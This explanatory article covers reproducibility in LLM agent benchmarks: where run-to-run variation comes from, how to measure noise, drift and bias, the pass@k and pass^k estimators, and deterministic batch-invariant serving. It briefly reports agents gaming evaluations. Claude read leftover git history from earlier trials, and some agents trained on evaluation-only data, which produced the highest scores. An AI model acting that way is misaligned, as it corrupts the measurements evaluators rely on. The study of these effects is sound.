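# Reproducible benchmarks for LLM agents: mocked tools, frozen environments and fair comparison

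## How an agent test run works and where randomness enters

An LLM agent is a large language model together with a program, called the harness, that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The harness builds the model's prompts, runs the tool calls the model writes and determines when the run ends. Companies use agents to repair software, operate websites and answer customers. Before they rely on an agent or switch to a new one, they usually test it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded.

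An agent can get different results each time it runs the same test, whereas ordinary software normally gives the same result. The model may take different steps on each attempt, and its surroundings also change as shops alter their web pages, databases fill up, and model providers update their systems without notice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on one benchmark and found that an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points can therefore be luck. To compare agents fairly, designers of reproducible benchmarks try to keep the environment fixed and measure the variation that remains.

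Many of the terms below appear in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a run is one pass over the whole benchmark. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including files, databases, websites, the clock and any simulated user. A trajectory is the full record of a trial, with model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial succeeded.

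### One trial, from request to grade

For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that the kettle from order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has an order-lookup tool, which returns the price and delivery date, and a refund tool, which records a refund in the shop's database. It can also reply to the customer or hand the case to a human colleague. Shop policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery.

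Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variability in agents, use a similar refund agent and describe its operation as a state machine. At round *r* the state is

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ)

where G is the customer's goal, Cᵣ the conversation so far, Mᵣ memory and retrieved material such as the refund policy, Toolsᵣ the available tools, and Eᵣ the condition of the environment: the order database, the clock, the support queue. The harness turns part of this state into a text, the context, and sends it to the model. Four steps follow.

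- The model produces an output, Yᵣ.
- The harness reads an action out of it: Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ).
- The environment carries out the action and returns an observation: Oᵣ = Env(Aᵣ; Eᵣ).
- The harness records all this in a new state: Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ).

In the first round of the refund trial, Y₁ is a line of code that names the lookup tool and order A173. The observation shows that the order was for one $64 kettle, delivered 12 days ago. In the second round, the model calls the refund tool for $64, and the database changes. In the third, the model writes to the customer, and the harness stops the loop.

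The grader then compares the database with the expected state, which contains one refund of $64 on order A173 and no other change. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) grade this way in *τ-bench*, an early and influential benchmark of this type, and also check that the agent's messages contain the required information. They concede that a pass does not guarantee that the agent followed the rules. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but may still leave the database in the correct state.

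Small differences matter more in an agent than in a chatbot because of this loop. If Y₁ had named the human colleague instead of the lookup tool, O₁ would have been different, and so would every later state. In a chatbot, the same difference might only have changed the wording of a reply.

### The layers at which variation enters

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by layer and identify the control available at each layer. Their typology ends with the consequences for the business. In a benchmark trial, the final step is grading, and the grader can also add variation.

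| Layer | What may differ in the refund trial | Available control |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The model hands the case over instead of looking up the order | Fix the seed and sampling settings, or repeat the trial and measure |
| Model serving | The same prompt yields slightly different token probabilities | Self-host the model and control its versions, numerical routines and batching; with a hosted model, pin the version if the provider allows it |
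| Context construction | A document search retrieves another version of the refund policy | Freeze or replay retrieved text, memory and tool lists |
| Parsing and retries | A malformed tool call leads to a retry in one trial and ends another | Fix the parser, validation rules and time limits |
| Tool and environment responses | The lookup times out, or the order is now 31 days old | Start from a snapshot (a saved state) or use a mock (a stand-in for the live tool) |
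| Grading | A model judge accepts a reply on one reading and rejects it on the next | Grade with code where possible; otherwise repeat the judgement and check it against people |

Token sampling is the layer where randomness is deliberate. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, the candidates are four next steps for the refund agent: look up the order (0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). The sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.637, the agent looks up the order; if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, the agent escalates, and so on. About one trial in five would begin with a handover to a human. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks, and halving it from 1 to 0.5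 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.869.

The random draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. If the generator's state isn't fixed, the output is a sample from a distribution, Yᵣ ~ D(P(· | Sᵣ)), where P is the model's probabilities and D is the sampling procedure. Fixing that state, Rᵣ, makes the output a function, Yᵣ = D(P(· | Sᵣ), Rᵣ), so the same inputs give the same output. A sampled trial is therefore repeatable in principle, provided the model returns exactly the same probabilities each time.

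Hosted models often fail that condition. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, attributes this to providers batching requests, silently updating models and replacing low-level numerical routines. Identical calls can therefore return different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting that removes the random draw. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, gives the same warning about hosted agents, whose internal settings outsiders cannot inspect. Where repeated runs were not feasible, it treats a score as a single point estimate rather than a stable average.

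The harness handles context construction and parsing, which testers easily overlook. If a document search returns the same two policy pages in a different order on the second trial, the model receives a different prompt, so the second trial does not repeat the first.

The refund agent's environment consists of database tools and a simulated customer. In τ-bench, the tools are plain Python functions, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect. The customer is played by a language model whose replies are sampled. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a later study of the benchmark, splits the hidden state into a database factor and a user factor, with deterministic transitions for database calls and random ones for messages to the user. Two trials can therefore start from identical data and still diverge because the customer mentions a second item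 later in one of them. Yao and colleagues accept this variation, but they wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final database is correct, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous wording.

Grading can be free of variation if the grader is code. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service voice agents, compares hashes (short fingerprints of the contents) of the final and expected databases and passes the trial if they match. Code has trouble judging whether a reply explained the refund clearly, so many benchmarks use a language model to judge such questions, which reintroduces variation. In *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for data-engineering agents, two judge models scored the same outputs three times. The standard deviation for a single case was 6.35 points with one judge and 1.99 with the other, with a worst case above 55, while rule-based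 scripts returned identical scores. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, reports a similar gap between judges. Over four readings of the same 52 submissions, a judge using GPT-6 Astra gave a consistent overall grade to 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% for one using Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator who saw only the grades could easily mistake the judge's inconsistency for inconsistency in the agents.

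### Noise, drift and bias

Noise is variation between trials or runs under the same nominal settings. The refund agent succeeds in seven of ten trials, then in eight of the next ten, with no change to the setup. Averaging over more trials reduces the effect of noise, as long as the trials are independent. Anthropic's guide describes a common exception, in which a shortage of memory makes several trials fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

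Drift is change over calendar time, in the environment or in the served model. For example, if a test uses the real clock, a refund that is correct in March, when the kettle order is 12 days old, becomes an error in April, when the order is past the 30-day limit. Running a thousand trials in one afternoon would not reveal this, because they all share the same date. To guard against drift, *Belief-State Engine* ran the methods it compared on the same day, with paired seeds, and pinned the model version where the provider offered one.

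Bias is a systematic advantage for one arm (one of the two systems being compared). Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history, a log of code changes, left behind by earlier trials. If arm B always ran after arm A in the same folder, B could benefit from A's work. Graders can also favour an arm. METR, an independent evaluator, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Running more trials does not remove bias, and it makes the tester more confident in an incorrect difference between the arms.

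A deterministic grader can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. One fault was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", an error it would have repeated on every run. After Anthropic fixed such bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. It is not possible to tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from grading and how much from the harness.

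Drift can also turn into bias, for example when a team tests arm A in March and arm B in April. Alternating the two arms' trials on the same days exposes both to much the same conditions.

### What "reproducible" can mean

Researchers disagreed about what "reproducible" means before LLM agents existed. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) surveyed the definitions used across the sciences and found little agreement. His own definition requires independent investigators to reach the same conclusion by following the original team's documentation. He distinguishes degrees of reproducibility by whether the raw outcome, the analysis of it, or only its interpretation is the same. In agent testing, people use "reproducible" to mean at least three different things.

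Reproducing a trajectory means getting every output and tool result again, token for token. This is a very strict form of Gundersen's outcome reproducibility, and it requires control of every layer up to the grade. It is most useful for diagnosis. An engineer who wants to know why the agent refunded the wrong order needs to reproduce that particular trial, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for this purpose.

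Reproducing the test conditions means that another team can start from the same database, date, tools, harness and grader, though the trajectories may differ. Benchmark designers can make this possible by publishing a description, their code and their data, the three kinds of documentation that Gundersen distinguishes.

Reproducing a conclusion means that a second team also finds agent A better than agent B, perhaps with different seeds and refund cases. None of the trajectories have to match. This is the result that matters to someone choosing between the agents.

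The strictest of these makes a result easy to check, but it is not the best evidence because it ties the result to one set of circumstances. If an agent succeeded by luck, an exact replay reproduces the success without showing that the agent would succeed again under other conditions. Gundersen remarks that rerunning the same program on the same hardware shows only that someone else can run it, and that a conclusion becomes more certain when it holds under changed conditions.

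### Which variation to remove and which to measure

A benchmark designer should remove variation in the environment but measure variation in the agent, which users will encounter. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend freezing or replaying the environment when testing reproducibility, and describing the deployed agent's behaviour as a distribution over many trials. If a shop's agent handles a refund correctly nine times in ten, a tester who fixes one seed and gets the same trajectory each time will see only passes or only failures, and will miss the one-in-ten failure rate that customers would face.

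Agent runs can vary even when the tools behave identically. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, with ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. Across the 1,140 trajectories, the order of tool calls was similar from trial to trial (0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical), the arguments passed to the tools were less so (0.69), and the final texts matched exactly in under 5% of comparisons. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, but tasks with a stable order of tool calls had a success rate of 90.2%, against 61.2% for the rest. The study is small, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Because they ran through providers' interfaces at temperature 1, the results don't separate sampling effects from serving effects, but they do rule out the tools as a source of the variation.

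Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as a property of the agent, to report alongside accuracy. For a task with success rate *p*, they compute (2*p* − 1)², then average over tasks. A task the agent completes half the time scores 0, one it completes nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one it always completes or always fails scores 1. The measure therefore cannot replace accuracy. They score the similarity of trajectories separately, since an agent may reach the same result by different routes.

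The agent and its environment are not always easy to separate. A simulated customer belongs to the environment, yet Yao and colleagues deliberately let the customer's wording vary, because a support agent must cope with different phrasings of the same request. They introduced pass^k to measure this, defined as the chance that all *k* trials succeed. Real lookup tools also time out, and a test whose tools never fail can't show how the agent handles timeouts. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run all tasks under normal conditions, run them again with injected timeouts and error messages, and divide the second success rate by the first. If faults are injected on a schedule, a tester can expose both arms of a comparison to the same timeouts, which would occur at random with a live service.

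## How much identical runs differ

Rerunning an agent with nothing changed is the direct way to measure how much of its benchmark score is luck. Bjarnason and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in an open-source Python project and is graded with unit tests.

The researchers ran each of three open-weight models with each of two harnesses. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The researchers wrote one harness, the minimal nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained in it. Each combination ran ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The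 table gives the mean and standard deviation, over ten runs, of the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
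| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two teams that each run the same agent on the benchmark once will get scores about 1.7 points apart on average. The highest and lowest scores lie further apart, which explains the ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. Large differences can't be explained by this variation. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, many times the difference that chance could produce.

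Testers often set the temperature to zero, hoping for repeatable results. In this study, the standard deviation was no lower at zero in any of the six combinations. It was higher in four, though with only ten runs per figure, the increases may be due to chance. Results still varied at zero because the software that serves a model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt.

Temperature can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature zero with nano-agent and 15 points lower with R2E-Gym, while the other two models' scores changed by at most 1.6 points. A team that tested DeepSWE-preview at zero and deployed it at 1.0 would have measured a much weaker agent than its users got, and its scores would still have been noisy.

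### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues identified the first token at which two trajectories for the same task differ. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1.0 and token 32 at temperature zero. Temperature zero therefore delays the first difference, but it still typically occurs within the first 1% of the trajectory. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so its probabilities for every later token also differ.

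One example concerns Django, a framework for building websites, whose Paginator class divides long lists into pages. The task was to add a method that lets a program loop over the pages. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one trial continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In the first trial, the agent then searched a single file, whose path it had assumed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code. It found the right file both times, but in the first trial it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which caused a Python syntax error, and the task failed. In the second, it put the method in the correct place and succeeded.

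The case shows how a change in wording can lead to a different tool call and then a different result. The wording may not have been decisive, though, since the two trajectories also differed at many later points. Most early differences are probably harmless, as differences in tool arguments were in Yagubyan's study.

Yagubyan scored how similar two trials were in the order of their tool calls (0.87) and in the arguments of those calls (0.69). For order, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one trial's list of tools into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from one. For arguments, he took the share of name-and-value pairs that two calls had in common. A step where the trials called different tools scored zero on arguments, so the 0.69 partly reflects differences in which tools were called.

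He also reports that 60% of first divergences fell in the first two steps. This is weaker evidence of early divergence than it looks, because even the hard tasks averaged only about three tool calls, which left little room to diverge later. More usefully, he found that argument similarity was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. This difference was larger than the differences between models.

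On a desktop, the environment itself can also differ between runs. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical programs, found that two clean resets one minute apart gave different first screenshots. It also describes two trials that took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. Over three runs of 361 tasks, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, scored zero in one trial and above zero in another.

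### Two ways to count repeated successes

Two measures describe what a user can expect from several attempts, which an average success rate does not. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which matters to a programmer who can ask for five patches, test them and keep one that works. pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which matters to a shop that needs every refund to be right.

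Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks, each task gets *m* trials, and task *i* succeeds in *cᵢ* of them. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, with C(*a*, *b*) = 0 when *b* is larger than *a*, the estimators are

pass@k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*m* − *cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials drawn at random from the recorded ones succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the refund agent solves a task in 6 of 10 trials and *k* is 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw the three trials. Four of these draws contain only failures, so pass@3 = 1 − 4/120 = 0.967. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 = 20/120 = 0.167.

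| *k* | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.024 |

Computing pass^3 as 0.6³ = 0.216 gives too high a result on average, because 0.6 is itself an estimate from ten trials. The estimators above avoid this bias, but they are still rough for a single task when *k* is large. Here pass@5 is exactly 1 because only four of the ten trials failed, so any five must include a success. Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of such chance results.

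For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (tasks solved at least once in five runs) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (tasks solved in all five) of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks with mixed results, which was about 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. The remaining tasks ended the same way in every run, even though the trajectories nearly always diverged at the start.

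Agents with similar pass@k scores can have very different pass^k scores. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve chains of calls to simulated web services. The services were deterministic mocks, so the variation again came from the model side. All 19 models had a pass@5 between 85.4% and 92.3%, but their pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The smallest GPT-5.4 model in the test had a pass^5 26.3 points below its average success rate, while the gap for the strongest models was 1.8 to 3.8 points. On these tasks the models differed mainly in how dependably they could do the work, and keeping only the best of five attempts would have hidden most of that difference.

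### One task, many trials

Identical runs can differ much more on a single task than on the average of 500, and a company often cares about one job of its own. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business software, such as accounting and personnel systems, and restored it to the same saved state before every trial. On one task, which starts from a staff grievance and continues through several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three trials. It passed no checks in the worst trial and failed only the ticketing system part in the best. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10.

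Shi and colleagues conclude that the environment can't have caused the differences, since it started from an identical state each time. They are probably right, but pages can still load at different speeds after an identical start. They also chose these cases as striking examples. On the whole benchmark, the best of three trials scored about 8 points higher than a single trial, averaged over the four models they ran repeatedly.

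Three trials can show that an agent is erratic, but they give only a vague idea of how its results are distributed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 312 trials of one task, 52 for each of the six pairings of three harnesses with two open-weight models. In each trial, an agent tries to improve working code for a model that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the chance that the finished model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The starting code scored 0.7148.

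The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation from trial to trial was 0.0107, so a single trial is weak evidence of which pairing is better. Three trials do not help much. When the researchers took three trials from each of two pairings that used the same model, the pairing with the lower true average scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Telling apart pairings this close takes tens of trials or more.

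Measurement error contributes almost nothing to the spread between runs. Retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.0005. But the models ran on hosted services whose software could change without notice, so some of the spread may come from such changes rather than from noise.

The choice of model can still matter. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced one model with a larger one from the same family, the average rose by 0.0091, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. But a team that tried each model once would have seen the smaller one do better 28% of the time. The pairings happened to be close in quality, and the same noise would matter less on a task where they differed more.

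In ten of the 312 trials, the agent broke the rules about data, for example by training on labelled flights that it was only allowed to use for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so anyone who simply keeps the best attempt may keep one that broke the rules. The figures above exclude all ten. Among attempts that followed the rules, keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did.

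### Steady totals and unsteady tasks

Some of this evidence is dated. The three models in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues date from 2025, Yagubyan's are as old or older, and newer versions have replaced those in *SaaS-Bench*. OpenAI also stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after an audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems examined, and signs that leading models had memorised the solutions.

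In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) recount that history and offer a replacement with 100 new programming tasks written by practising engineers. They ran seven models five times each in October 2026. Graders award partial credit, so a task's score can vary without switching between pass and fail. Results for four of the models follow. Each interval is a 95% range for the five-run average and accounts only for run-to-run noise.

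| Model | Mean score (%) | Run-to-run interval (points) | Standard deviation within a task (points) | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±1.9 | 13.6 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±1.5 | 7.3 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±0.4 | 16.9 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±1.5 | 11.0 | 9 | 1 |

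Newer models still vary between identical runs. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 tasks in at least one run, but on only 9 of them in every run. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on fewer tasks but did so more consistently. The true variation may be somewhat larger, because the researchers discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

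Totals vary so much less than tasks because independent ups and downs partly cancel. If task *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, and trials are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score is

(1/*N*) √(Σᵢ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

The standard deviation of the score across identical runs cannot exceed 5 percentage points for 100 tasks or 2.2 points for 500. A task contributes most to it when the agent succeeds half the time, and nothing when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

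Claude Fable 5.1's total score varies the least of any model in the table, even though its scores on individual tasks vary the most. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute this to averaging, but averaging can explain only part of it. Averaging over 100 tasks would shrink a per-task standard deviation of 16.9 points to about 1.7, and five such runs would give an interval near ±1.5, like those of the other models. The model's interval of ±0.4 is probably partly due to luck, since five runs are too few to estimate a spread well.

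The same cancellation can leave the total unchanged even when individual results change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran agents three times on 555 customer-management tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both the second and third runs, but 15 tasks went from passing to failing and 15 others from failing to passing. Its average pass rate was 85.5%, but it passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three runs.

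Often a minority of tasks accounts for most of the variation between identical runs. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark of scientific forecasting, ran a model called Astra Max five times on 29 tasks, and four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the within-task variation. Identifying such tasks once and repeating only those may be unreliable, because the share of tasks that appear unstable can change from one small set of trials to the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the results of an agent using the model Sonnet varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks in a first set of repeated trials. In a second set, which used 50 of the same tasks and the same configuration, they varied on 46%.

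Agents that have nearly mastered a benchmark vary little in score between identical runs. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks, and 48 tasks received the same score every time. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so extra attempts barely raised the score. The agent still took different routes. For example, it cleaned up a column of film titles correctly in all five trials, but needed seven batches of actions in one trial and two in another.

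The same model, GPT-6 Astra, is far less predictable on harder tasks. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, gave it three attempts at each of 20 worlds, with different random noise each time. It solved 11, 13 and 13 worlds in the three rounds. It solved 16 worlds at least once, but only 8 every time. Part of this variation comes from the changed noise rather than the agent. Still, the contrast with the desktop tasks is consistent with the formula, which gives chance the most room when success rates are near one half.

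Total scores can also vary between identical runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks graded by a language model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If chance affected each task independently, the standard deviation at that mean would be at most 4.7 points, and less if some tasks are easier than others. Results on many tasks therefore probably rose or fell together within a run. The grader may be one cause, because it writes a new list of key points each time it grades a task, but the published runs do not separate its effect from the agent's.

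*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, did attempt that separation. Complete reruns of two models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. When the researchers regraded a fixed set of trajectories, the scores still varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points. Each figure rests on only three repeats, too few to rank them reliably, but the grader's noise was similar in size to the variation between full reruns.

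## Seeds, zero temperature and deterministic model serving

Agents gave different results from run to run even at temperature zero, where the model makes no random choices. Temperature and the seed each control one part of how a token is picked, and neither controls the arithmetic that comes first. For every possible next token *i*, the model computes a score *zᵢ*, called a logit. The sampling program then turns the scores into probabilities:

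*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. The formula has no value at *T* = 0, so serving programs treat zero as an instruction to take the token with the highest score, which researchers call greedy decoding. At that setting the seed, which fixes the random draws, has no effect.

A seed guarantees the same choice only if the probabilities are also the same. The refund agent looks up the order when the random number is below 0.637. If the seed produces 0.6365 and a rerun computes the probability as 0.636, the agent escalates the case instead, even though the seed has not changed. At temperature zero, a small numerical difference changes the choice if it swaps the order of the two highest scores.

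### Why identical requests get different numbers

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a machine that keeps three significant digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which the machine stores as 1250.

When a computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1234 down to 1230 twice and ends with 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which it rounds up to 1240. Real chips work in binary and usually keep more precision, but they have the same problem. In one demonstration, a program added eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals,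 although the exact sum is zero.

A model's scores come from very long sums, which a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, divides among many cores. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations that produce a language model's outputs almost never add the cores' results in the order they arrive. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because this order is unpredictable.

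The order of addition depends instead on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. A large batch gives every core whole sums to compute, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs, but each user controls only their own request.

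To measure how much output varies at temperature zero, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so most of the variation arose later in the text.

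### When rounding changes a token

At temperature zero, rounding differences change the output only where the two highest token scores are almost equal. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the scores that a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, computed for the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The highest-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Nothing changed when they ran each text alone twice, so batching was the cause.

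Even such a low rate can alter most long texts. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 1,000-token text would have an 85% chance of at least one change. The rate varies with the model and the text, though. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a deterministic serving system, compared Llama-3.1-8B outputs from a busy server with outputs from requests that ran alone. The two usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and sometimes for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

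Higher precision reduces the problem. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared number formats, the leading token changed at 320 positions with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, at 45 with the more precise float16, and at none with 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit format roughly doubles the memory and computing required.

Someone who tests a server with texts of only one length can wrongly conclude that it is deterministic. For texts of 256 tokens, batching altered the gap between the top two scores at about 55% of positions. For texts of 512 tokens, it didn't alter the gap at any position, because the software happened to add numbers in the same order at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, the effect disappeared in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16.

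Batching also affects sampling above temperature zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open-weight models 50 times in each configuration and recorded the token probabilities. Batching noticeably changed probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 but had very little effect on those near 0 or 1. This pattern follows from the formula for *pᵢ*. With two candidate tokens at temperature 1, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01δ when *p* is 0.99.

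Fu and colleagues expect these shifts to affect sampled text, but they did not measure this directly. The shifts can prevent a seed from reproducing a trajectory. They probably matter little compared with the randomness from sampling when results are averaged over many sampled trials.

### Making the server deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab proposes batch invariance as the remedy, which means a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. This requires new kernels (small GPU programs that each carry out one operation) for three operations that add up many numbers.

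Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's sum on a single core, even if this leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, standard software switches between methods according to the size of the matrices. The batch-invariant kernel uses one method for all sizes, which made it about 20% slower in the lab's tests. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% performance loss with the same kernels on their own GPU, so the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware and the size of the task.

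Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant. A single request can require a sum too long for one core to compute quickly, so standard software divides the earlier tokens into however many equal parts will keep the GPU busy. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 at one moment and two parts of 500 at another. The batch-invariant kernel uses parts of a fixed size, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. The software also arranges the earlier tokens the same way whether it has just processed them or saved them from a previous step.

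With all three changes, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The main drawback was slower generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The guarantee also applies only to a particular combination of hardware and software. A team with a different GPU may get different text, but it will get the same text on every run.

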